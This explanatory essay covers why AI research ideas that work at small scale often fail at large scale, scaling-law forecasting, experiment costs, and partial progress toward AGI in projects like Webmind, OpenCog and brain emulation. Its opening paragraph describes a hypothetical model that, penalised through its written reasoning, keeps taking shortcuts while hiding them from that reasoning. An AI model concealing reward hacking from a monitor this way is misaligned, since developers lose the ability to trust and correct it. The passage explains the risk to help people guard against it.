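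Developers also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and a mistake in training could damage this check without anyone noticing. Suppose a team penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. It would mention fewer shortcuts, and anyone counting those mentions would think the penalty was working.

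## Why do ideas that work in theory or at small scale fail at large scale?

A training run can go as planned and still disappoint because the new idea it uses helps less than small tests suggested. Researchers publish far more improvements to the transformer than developers adopt, and in 2021 a group at Google tried to find out why.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation. Most of the modifications did not help. Most of those that did were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. This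 suggests that the original gains depended on details of the surrounding code.

To check whether it had built the others badly, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review its work, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, in case the fixed settings had put it at a disadvantage. Only two beat the first attempt, and the better one cut the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the standard transformer's 2.182.

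Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications (the paper counts 20, including the unmodified baseline). The models had 1.2 billion parameters, and the team trained the baseline three times to measure how much its scores varied by chance. Six modifications scored above that range, six scored below it, and seven fell within it. Only two gains remained after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of the two, HybridNorm, broke down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%.

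However, two of the ideas that did badly in Tencent's test are now in some of the largest open models. Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, lowered accuracy by six points in the test, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) uses them in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Hyper-connections, which add extra channels between layers, lowered accuracy by two points and failed to train at 3 billion parameters, but *DeepSeek-V4* includes a mathematically constrained version. Tencent did not tune the settings for each method, so its test shows which ideas work without special effort but is much weaker evidence of what a determined team could achieve with them.

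### Gains with a different cause

Sometimes an improvement is real but comes from something other than the idea that gets the credit. A well-known example is PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017 that replaced an older one called TRPO. Both are designed to stop any single update from changing the model's behaviour too much. TRPO does this with a compute-heavy calculation, which PPO replaces with a faster shortcut called clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. PPO scored higher, and researchers generally credited the clipping.

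The standard PPO program also contained nine other changes that its paper barely described, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, separated these details from the algorithm. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination to control simulated bodies, with these average rewards:

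| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with added details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On the Hopper task, the details raised PPO's score by about 370 points and TRPO's by about 420, while switching algorithms changed the score by at most 99. On Humanoid, TRPO, the older algorithm, beat PPO when it included the details. Clipping seemed to help on Walker, but removing it made little difference on Humanoid.

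Later studies found the same sensitivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites one that trained 250,000 agents and another that listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. According to the survey, the most important detail is how the program handles the end of a run. A simulated robot that falls over can earn no more reward, so its future value is zero, but a robot that is still walking when a time limit stops it has a future value that is not zero. A program that treats both endings alike gives the model wrong information about every robot that walks well enough to reach the limit.

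A new method can also look good because the old one was poorly tuned. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and papers proposing replacements have often claimed that these train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. On a small model, changing just the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

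Testing optimisers with the same settings can be unfair, because the best settings differ between them. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers could reverse late in a run, as the learning rate fell. A team that stopped its tests early to save money could therefore pick the wrong optimiser.

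### Advantages that change with size

Even the gains that remained after fair tuning shrank as the models grew. The best optimisers in Wen's study were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If the advantage kept falling at that rate, it would be gone by about 3 billion. The study's own fit predicted that Muon, one of the leading alternatives, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

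A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss of the old method falls with computing power $C$ as $E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, and that of the new method as $E + B\,C^{-\beta}$, where $E$ is error that no amount of training removes. To match the new method, the old one needs $G$ times as much computing power, where

$$G = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

If the two exponents are equal, $G$ is the same at every scale, and a small test gives the right answer. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the advantage shrinks as $C$ grows and eventually becomes a disadvantage. If $\beta$ is larger, the advantage grows, and the new method may look worse in a small test. A single small run measures $G$ at only one scale, so it can't show which case applies.

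Muon has done better in practice than the 7-billion-parameter prediction suggests. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further gain from applying Muon separately to each attention head (one of the parallel units that relate tokens to each other), and says the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 saw the same benefit. The prediction may have been wrong, or the modified versions may scale better than the original. Adoption by several laboratories is good evidence that Muon is usable at large scale, but it does not show how much faster Muon is, because a developer could prefer it to AdamW just for using less memory.

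In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7 times, which suggests that improvements that work individually partly overlap when combined.

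That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at the weaker of two performance levels and 29-fold at the stronger. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, it was 352-fold. Together with the other changes they studied, this would bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold, most of it from ideas that help mainly at large scale.

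*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 estimate, looked for changes in the exponents and found that they contributed little. It fitted a model to published results. Gundlach and colleagues instead ran experiments, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and their figure for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) regards the bias towards large scales as conclusively established. That seems too strong, although the comparison with LSTMs makes the bias plausible for the most important architectural change of the period. The same paper describes an extreme case where a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough computing power to use it. In that case, a laboratory that rejected every idea with a poor small-scale result would reject some of the best ones.

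### MiniMax and cheaper attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax has given an unusually frank account of an idea that looked good at small scale. In a standard transformer, the attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. *MiniMax-01* (2025) compared several hybrid models with one billion parameters. Each used full attention in one layer out of eight and a method that needs less computation in the rest. The paper chose a version of linear attention for those remaining layers.

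MiniMax's hybrid attention looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention (MiniMax, 2025). But nobody knew whether the test would still be reliable at the next scale, or what other weaknesses it missed. For M2, a later model with 230 billion parameters, MiniMax went back to full attention.

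The team had also tried a hybrid model, in which some layers used sliding-window attention and so could attend only to nearby tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the hybrid scored 85.6 on a general-knowledge test, against 85.5 for full attention, and that the two tied in mathematics. On one test of handling long texts, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72. A team that tested only shorter texts would have concluded that the hybrid reduced computation without hurting performance.

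Part of the difficulty was hardware and software. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax found that many implementations left processors idle while data loaded, and that linear attention was far more sensitive to rounding. It also lacked established ways to reuse earlier computation when a conversation continues. Full attention had mature software for all of this. Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. For some ideas, suitable machines took decades to arrive. Hooker expected more specialised chips to make it even more expensive to try something different, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion, another way of generating text, as a possible current example.

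Kimi K3, a large model that mostly uses linear attention, came out in July 2026, only nine months after MiniMax's account. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts linear attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers, and K3.1 Pro, the November update, keeps all 69. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot AI puts K3's training efficiency at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, although this includes better data and other changes. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer describes the custom GPU code and new ways of dividing the work that made the design fast enough to train.

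MiniMax also found a solution. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept ordinary attention but applied it to a small selection of the text. A lightweight component scores blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 blocks for the main calculation. The team chose this design partly because it could reuse existing software and hardware. In a model with 109 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, it matched full attention. For a text of a million tokens, it cut the arithmetic in attention 28-fold. The measured speedup was 14-fold for reading the text and under 8-fold for generating a reply, so much of the theoretical saving was lost on real chips. MiniMax has since released a model, M3, that uses this design.

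*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a sliding-window hybrid that matched or beat full attention after its developers added a small learned term that lets the model attend to nothing when nothing is relevant. MiniMax had experimented with a similar term, but attributed its own problem to having converted a model that already used full attention, because further training could hardly change the patterns that model had learned. The MiMo result came within a year of M2 and showed that less compute-intensive attention can work at scale.

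### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers reduce these risks by training a series of small models and fitting a scaling law. A simple one is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Take $E = 1.9$, the value Gundlach and colleagues used. Suppose a run with $10^{18}$ operations ends at a loss of 3.40 and one with $10^{20}$ ends at 2.88. Subtracting 1.9 leaves 1.50 and 0.98, so a hundredfold increase in computing power cuts the removable part of the loss to 65% of what it was. A run with $10^{24}$ operations is two more hundredfold steps away. The forecast is therefore

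$$1.9 + 0.98 \times 0.653^2 \approx 2.32$$

The two runs imply an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.092, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. They note that an earlier study, which used different data and a different tokenizer, got 0.154. With that exponent, the forecast from the second run would be 2.14, so a team has to fit the law to its own setup.

A loss slightly higher than forecast can also mean that a run wasted most of its computing power. If the large run ended at 2.36 instead of 2.32, the loss would be less than 2% worse, but on this curve a run with a little over a third of the computing power would have done as well. Comparing the result with the forecast can reveal a faulty or badly tuned run.

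The forecast assumes that the large run uses good settings, but the best settings change with size, and trying dozens of learning rates on a full-sized model takes too much compute. One solution is to fit a formula for the settings too. Wen and colleagues found the best settings for 12 combinations of model size and data, fitted a curve to each setting that mattered, and used the curves to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. When they did the full search for the AdamW optimizer at that size, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found. Another approach adjusts the initial weights and step sizes to the width of each layer, so that the best learning rate for a narrow model is also nearly the best for a wide one.

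A scaling law fitted to small models can fail for larger ones. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a scaling law implying that extra computing power should go mostly to larger models and less to more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the first study and partly to leaving some parameters out of the count. The two laws roughly agree over the range the first study tested, then diverge. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023 models, following the second law was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing power.

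Because of such surprises, developers scale up in stages, as OpenAI did before GPT-4.5. A team might test a change at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the final budget, and drop it if its advantage over the old method shrinks at each stage. The team also has to test the changes it keeps together, since their gains may overlap or one may destabilise another.

### What the experiments cost

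Those three stages together cost 11% as much as the final run. A team that took ten ideas through all three would spend more on the tests than on the final run. Teams drop most ideas early, but they start with many more than ten.

Actual spending seems to be even more heavily weighted towards experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The largest final training run in that period was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million, or 8% of the research and development total. Even if all three figures were at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The other models OpenAI released probably used much less computing power.

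The rest went on de-risking runs, other research and models that OpenAI never released, and the public figures do not separate these. The total is also uncertain, because it comes from investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year, and because Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI spread part of the cost over two years. Still, the final run was almost certainly a small part of the total. Estimating a new AI system's cost from its final run alone leaves out most of what the developer spent to find out that the run would work.

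### What the loss does not predict

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all the text, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on connecting distant facts, and a new design raises the loss on those tokens by 1.0, a severe failure. The average loss rises by only 0.001. Wen and colleagues ignored differences below 0.003 when they tuned their settings, so a test like theirs would not detect this failure.

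The Tencent study shows how misleading the average can be. One modification replaced the usual attention formula with a simpler one called a sigmoid. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy on the ability tests fell by 16 points. Attention Residuals had a loss 13% above the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by only 6 points, so ranking the two by loss would have put the less accurate one first. Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch mainly in changes to attention, and loss is a better guide for more ordinary variations. In the Google study, it correlated strongly with scores on language understanding and less strongly with scores on factual questions.

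Benchmark scores can also follow a trend without showing whether people will find the model useful. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as expected for its computing power, although many users were disappointed.

Testing the abilities themselves in small models works for some of them, but a small model may fail a hard task completely, whichever design it uses. MiniMax also found that harder tasks took more computing power to give a statistically clear result. Computing power was scarce, which is why its team was studying attention methods that need less of it, and the scarcity also limited how well the team could test those methods.

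## What if a design shows nothing until every part works?

Tests on small models can guide a developer only if a reduced version of a design gives some sign of what the full version can do. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and has been trying to build such a system since the 1990s, has argued that a partial version of a generally intelligent system may give very little sign. On this view, a team could have most of a sound design running and still get almost no results.

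### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes a system in which several mental processes help each other when they get stuck. They often get stuck because the number of possibilities grows too fast to search. A reasoning program with 1,000 facts can combine them in 499,500 pairs, and every conclusion it draws adds another fact. If a second process has identified which facts tend to occur together, the reasoning program can try those pairs first. A third process might create new concepts by combining old ones, and the reasoning program could discard the bad ones.

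The paper expresses this as a comparison of costs. In simplified form, let $c_A$ be the cost for process A to solve a problem alone, and $c_{ABA}$ the cost of translating the problem for process B, letting B work on it, and translating the result back. B helps A when

$$c_{ABA} < c_A$$

and there is synergy when each process can help the other in this way. Goertzel offers this as a definition and a step towards theorems. It does not prove that general intelligence needs synergy.

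In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) used a stronger version of the idea to explain why researchers could not agree on a test for being halfway to AGI. They imagined a design with ten critical parts. All ten produce human-level AGI, eight produce a badly impaired system, and six may produce one that can hardly do anything. They also assumed that, for any single task, a much simpler program could beat the six-part system. They called this "tricky cognitive synergy". If they are right, a simple program will outscore the unfinished AGI on any test of partial progress. One proposed test was to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Some researchers thought this captured the whole problem of AGI, and others thought a special-purpose machine could pass it.

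The assumption about simpler programs came partly from experience with OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, where preparing a component to work closely with the others usually took more effort than preparing a similar one to run alone.

### Adding parts and multiplying them

A small calculation shows how much depends on the way the parts combine. Let $q_i$ be the quality of part $i$, from 0 to 1. In one system, performance is the average of ten parts, and in the other it is their product:

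$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} q_i \qquad\qquad P = \prod_{i=1}^{10} q_i$$

Finished parts have a quality of 1, and a crude stand-in with a quality of 0.2 takes the place of each missing part.

| Finished parts | Additive system | Multiplicative system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 6 | 68% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 84% | 4% |
| 9 | 92% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a simple special-purpose program scores 10% on the same task. It beats the multiplicative system until nine of the ten parts are finished, but never beats the additive one. Small defects also lower the score more when the parts multiply. If each of the ten parts has a quality of 0.9, the additive system scores 90% and the multiplicative one 35%.

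Each finished part of the multiplicative system multiplies performance by five, so a team could still, in principle, track progress on a logarithmic scale. In practice, hardly any test could tell a score of 0.00001% from one of 0.00005%. If the parts instead did nothing until the last one was in place, even a perfect test of the whole system would show no progress before then.

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry too much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of a brain may not be much use either. Evidence from the brain only partly supports this. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented under their post that planning needs several brain areas to work together, but that damage to one small area can cause a rare and specific symptom. His description sounds like a mixture of the two systems in the table.

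Richard Loosemore, another commenter, argued that evolution found, by trial and error, a design in which small changes to the mechanism cause fairly small changes in behaviour. This seems a serious problem for the strongest form of the hypothesis. Natural selection does not reliably preserve a part that is useless until nine others are in place, so at least one route to general intelligence probably brought some benefit along the way. Loosemore still expected engineers who started from a different design to often get stuck, and recommended staying close to human psychology.

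### Webmind

Goertzel had already tried to build a system of this kind at Webmind, a company he co-founded in the late 1990s to create a thinking machine. It grew to about 130 people. A week after it closed, he gave a candid account of it in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001).

The design had modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. When these began to work together in 1999, the team thought it was very close to real intelligence. But the growing complexity strained the code, and the company's Brazilian engineers rewrote the core from scratch. At the end of 2000, the team again thought it was very close. Early in 2001 it completed version 0.5, the first in which all the modules worked together across many machines.

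Version 0.5 ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it, and its behaviour depended on hundreds of parameters that affected one another. The slowness made the parameters harder to tune because it limited the number of experiments. Engineers can test 20 independent parameters with two possible values each in 40 runs, but if the parameters interact, there are about a million combinations, which would take 120 years to try at an hour each. Engineers can search more cleverly than that, but they still need many runs.

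Goertzel nevertheless called the system "a wonderful ¾ finished thinking machine". One engineer had just rewritten its most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of code, and Goertzel expected changes like this to make the system several orders of magnitude faster. In its bankruptcy notice, the company said the system was scheduled to be finished in mid-2002. Webmind said the immediate cause of its collapse was that an investor pulled out while arranging to wire the money.

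Webmind's products are what we would expect from tricky cognitive synergy. The company found that it could build a simpler program to predict financial markets from the news, leaving out most of the full engine. Its program for sorting documents also used only pieces of the engine's code. But the products would have looked the same if the full engine had been useless.

The tuning problem also affects ordinary machine-learning products. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described it at Google with the slogan "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a program that uses its readings has learned to subtract two. If someone repairs the thermometer, the program's answer will be two degrees too low. Improving one part can therefore make the whole system worse until engineers retrain the rest.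 Dividing a system into modules does not prevent this if the modules learn from one another's output.

### OpenCog, Hyperon and their dates

OpenCog continued the programme after Webmind. In the early 2010s, one of its developers argued that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and that, with adequate funding, the work was unlikely to take more than 20 years. The project's roadmap gave 2019–2021 for full human-level AGI.

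Goertzel has also given his own dates. In *Webmind* (2001), he promised a first version within 9 to 24 months if the remaining team found funding. He recalled in an interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that around 2007 he gave talks on reaching human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try". In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), he predicted the breakthrough for 2027–28, and in the Shapira interview later that year he said about 2029.

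| Forecast made | What was to happen | When | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A first Webmind that converses and learns | 2002–2003 | Funding |
| 2001 | A version that may compete with humans overall | Within a couple of years of the first | Funding |
| About 2007 | Human-level AGI | About 2017 | A very serious effort |
| Early 2010s | Full human-level AGI from OpenCog | 2019–2021 | None in the milestone itself |
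| January 2026 | Breakthrough to human-level AGI, by any route | 2027–28 | None |
| Later in 2026 | Human-level AGI, by any route | About 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | None |

The current version of the design is Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that when OpenCog began, hardware and data were too scarce for rapid experiments, so progress came mainly from thinking about the nature of intelligence. The ASI Alliance, which includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, released a first alpha version of Hyperon for developers in November 2025. OmegaClaw, a system built on Hyperon, connects a language model to a knowledge graph with its own memory and reasoning. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel (2026) describes OmegaClaw as "not yet an AGI". So far, Hyperon has produced a platform and an early agent system, and neither has demonstrated anything close to general intelligence.

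The same essay takes a different view of partial progress from the 2011 post. At a conference in 2026, Goertzel met several people who were asking AI agents to turn a pile of research papers, including his own, into one AGI program. He thinks this approach is intractable because even a component with a mathematical proof behind it needs a lot of adjustment before it works at full scale, and nobody can adjust dozens at once. He proposes adding one mechanism at a time and keeping it only if it helps.

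Goertzel now argues that a good mechanism should improve some measurements even while other mechanisms are missing, although he still expects an occasional jump when ten components start working together. To separate the value of each mechanism from the value of combining them, he suggests testing them in every combination. Suppose a system scores 10 with neither X nor Y, 12 with X, 11 with Y, and 25 with both. The separate gains total 3 points, but the two mechanisms together add 15, so 12 points come from the combination. Testing three mechanisms this way takes eight versions of the system, and testing ten takes 1,024.

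The set of tests this plan needs does not exist yet. When it does, Goertzel wants to train specialist programs on each test and use their scores as a baseline. A general system would not have to beat all the specialists, but it would have to recognise which one to use and apply what it learned in new areas. The plan also needs comparisons that keep the language model the same, because otherwise OmegaClaw could improve just by switching to a better model.

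### What the delay shows

An outside observer may be unable to tell a wrong design from an unfinished one for decades. The 2008 blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* asked whether Goertzel had been years ahead of the computing power he needed or was a cautionary tale, and Webmind's failure is consistent with either.

When Shapira raised the missed ten-year forecast, Goertzel replied that humanity "certainly didn't" try hard enough, and that the people who controlled the resources became serious only after ChatGPT. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because Webmind's AI team had 50 people at its peak, far fewer than OpenAI needed for GPT-4.5.

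How much the delay should count against the design depends on how likely a sound design was to be working by now. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody in 2001 gave the design a 30% chance of being sound. If a sound design with generous funding had an 80% chance of working by now, the lack of a working system would lower that 30% to about 8%. If a sound design with poor funding had only a 20% chance, the figure would fall to just 26%. The delay is therefore weaker evidence against a poorly funded design. But a project that had only a 20% chance over 25 years, even with a sound design, is unlikely to succeed in the next three unless its circumstances have changed a great deal.

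Goertzel thinks they have, because the world is now trying. But most of the new money has gone to language models, and he bases his 2029 date more on Ray Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing power than on any result from Hyperon.

The defence can also excuse any delay. In 2001 Goertzel quoted the entrepreneur Peter Voss as saying that nearly everyone with basically correct ideas about AGI lacked the resources to carry them out. Voss has his own AGI project, and in *The Secret is Out* he says that "just additional man-power" will solve its remaining engineering problems. Claims like this are hard to test unless they specify how much money the project needs, for how long, and what the system will be able to do at the end. Webmind's offer of a first version in 9 to 24 months came fairly close to specifying these things, but the funding it depended on was uncertain, so the missed date was only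 weak evidence against the design.

### LeCun's modular design

Yann LeCun's proposed architecture also has many parts, but researchers can test some of them separately. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes six modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world |
| World model | Predicts how the world would change after an action |
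| Cost | Scores states, using fixed drives and a learned estimate of future costs |
| Actor | Looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | Keeps track of past, present and predicted states |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task |

Most of the published progress has been in perception and the world model. Researchers train both to predict an abstract summary of the missing part of an image or video, which lets them ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories then picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in about 65–80% of attempts. The system chose each movement by predicting the results of different actions with the world model, much as the 2022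 paper proposed.

For the longer tasks, researchers gave the robot pictures of intermediate goals, such as the object in its gripper. In the full design, the system itself would have to break up the task, and the 2022 paper left open how the configurator could learn to do that. V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a learned world model can guide a robot, but much weaker evidence that the six modules would work together.

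LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, so it will be harder to blame a long delay on lack of funds. Its first published plans were to do fundamental research and develop products later. The robot results came from Meta, so they are not evidence of what AMI Labs can build.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a design that already works instead of inventing one. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap divides the job into three stages: scanning a brain finely enough to see its cells and connections, reconstructing the wiring from the images with software, and simulating the brain's activity on a computer. All three stages have to succeed before the copy can do what the brain did.

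The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them in 1986. OpenWorm, an open-source project, has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. It has built a detailed body that moves through simulated fluid, but not a worm whose full range of behaviour comes from a faithful copy of its nervous system. An older Skeptic article had warned that mapping a nervous system is not the same as modelling it.

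A wiring diagram leaves out a lot of what a simulation needs. It does not directly give the strength of each connection, or whether a signal excites or inhibits the next cell. It also omits the signals that chemicals carry between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, and the signals differed from predictions based on the anatomy. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm got further by adjusting the unknown values to fit recordings from real worms. It connected 136 simulated neurons to a body, which moved towards food in a worm-like zigzag.

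Recent results from fruit flies are more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to simulate the whole brain, with the same simple equation for every neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system and set the unknown values by training the model to detect motion. The model's activity then agreed with measurements from many earlier experiments.

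So a wiring diagram can be more useful than the long effort on the worm suggested, at least for particular circuits. These models still leave out much of a living fly's chemistry, learning and body. The human cortex has about 100 million times as many neurons as the worm, according to Skeptic. Emulation researchers can measure partial progress quite well, for example by checking how accurately their software traces cells or predicts a neuron's activity. But they can't use those measurements to calculate what percentage of a working mind they have built.

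### Why language models are easier to correct

Language models have improved measurably at almost every stage. Developers can watch the loss fall during training and test the model's abilities at each checkpoint. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that scores rose in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025, though it also warned that progress was outpacing the tests. Forecasts of this progress have tended to be too cautious, unlike Webmind's, which were too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow.

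Part of the advantage is financial, because a company whose results keep improving can raise money for the next step, which makes that step more likely to succeed. Goertzel complained to Shapira that people put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself in practice. If he is right, a sound design with no useful intermediate results could lose to a worse design that has them.

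But visible progress also makes mistakes easier to fix, whoever funds the work. Hugging Face caught its parallelism bug because a smaller model had scored better at the same stage. Webmind had no comparable standard for a partly tuned mind, and any of its hundreds of parameters could have been at fault. Frequent feedback therefore reduces execution risk. In the earlier formula, it raises $P(W \mid D)$, the chance that people get a sound design to work.

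Partial success is limited evidence that a design is sound. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) stressed that a system can meet some of the requirements for AGI without being extendable to the rest. Steady gains across many abilities count in favour of language models, since a badly wrong design would probably have stalled somewhere by now, but continual learning remains a gap.

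Average scores can hide such a gap, just as an average loss can. If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory, its average is 90%, but it might be almost useless in a job that depends on remembering last week's work. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues for giving more weight to the abilities that others depend on, and for checking that they remain stable over time. Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes mapping a system's strengths and weaknesses across human cognitive abilities. Either approach would be more informative than a single average, but neither can show how much the last missing ability will limit the rest of the system.

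Developers are also connecting language models to more and more other parts, including memory stores, code interpreters and programs that check proofs. In the Shapira interview, Goertzel cited a leak of some 600,000 lines of code from Anthropic's Claude Code as evidence of how much engineering surrounds the model.

A small change in that surrounding software can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. This is integration risk in a system that is already very capable, but a good test let people see the problem and measure how much the adapter helped.

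The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted test for AGI as a whole. It also points out that abilities spread across several systems do not amount to one system that has them all. Researchers have started testing combinations of abilities in more realistic work, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café with AI managers. A café manager has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and a serious weakness in any one of these could close the café. Overall performance in such a job may therefore be closer to the product of performance on each part than to the sum. The gap between clean tests and this sort of work is still hard to measure.

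## How long have sound ideas taken to become working systems?

A forecaster has to estimate how long a design that does nothing impressive today might take to work. One guide is how long earlier ideas took. The ideas behind current AI took from about three years to more than forty, and different obstacles delayed them.

Backpropagation calculates how much each of a network's parameters contributed to its error during training. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the core mathematics in 1970, but he was tracking rounding errors in computer programs, not working on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, and by 1989 LeCun had a network that read handwritten postcodes. Larger networks weren't practical until more data and faster chips were available. AlexNet took five or six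 days to train on 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection first presented in 2009.

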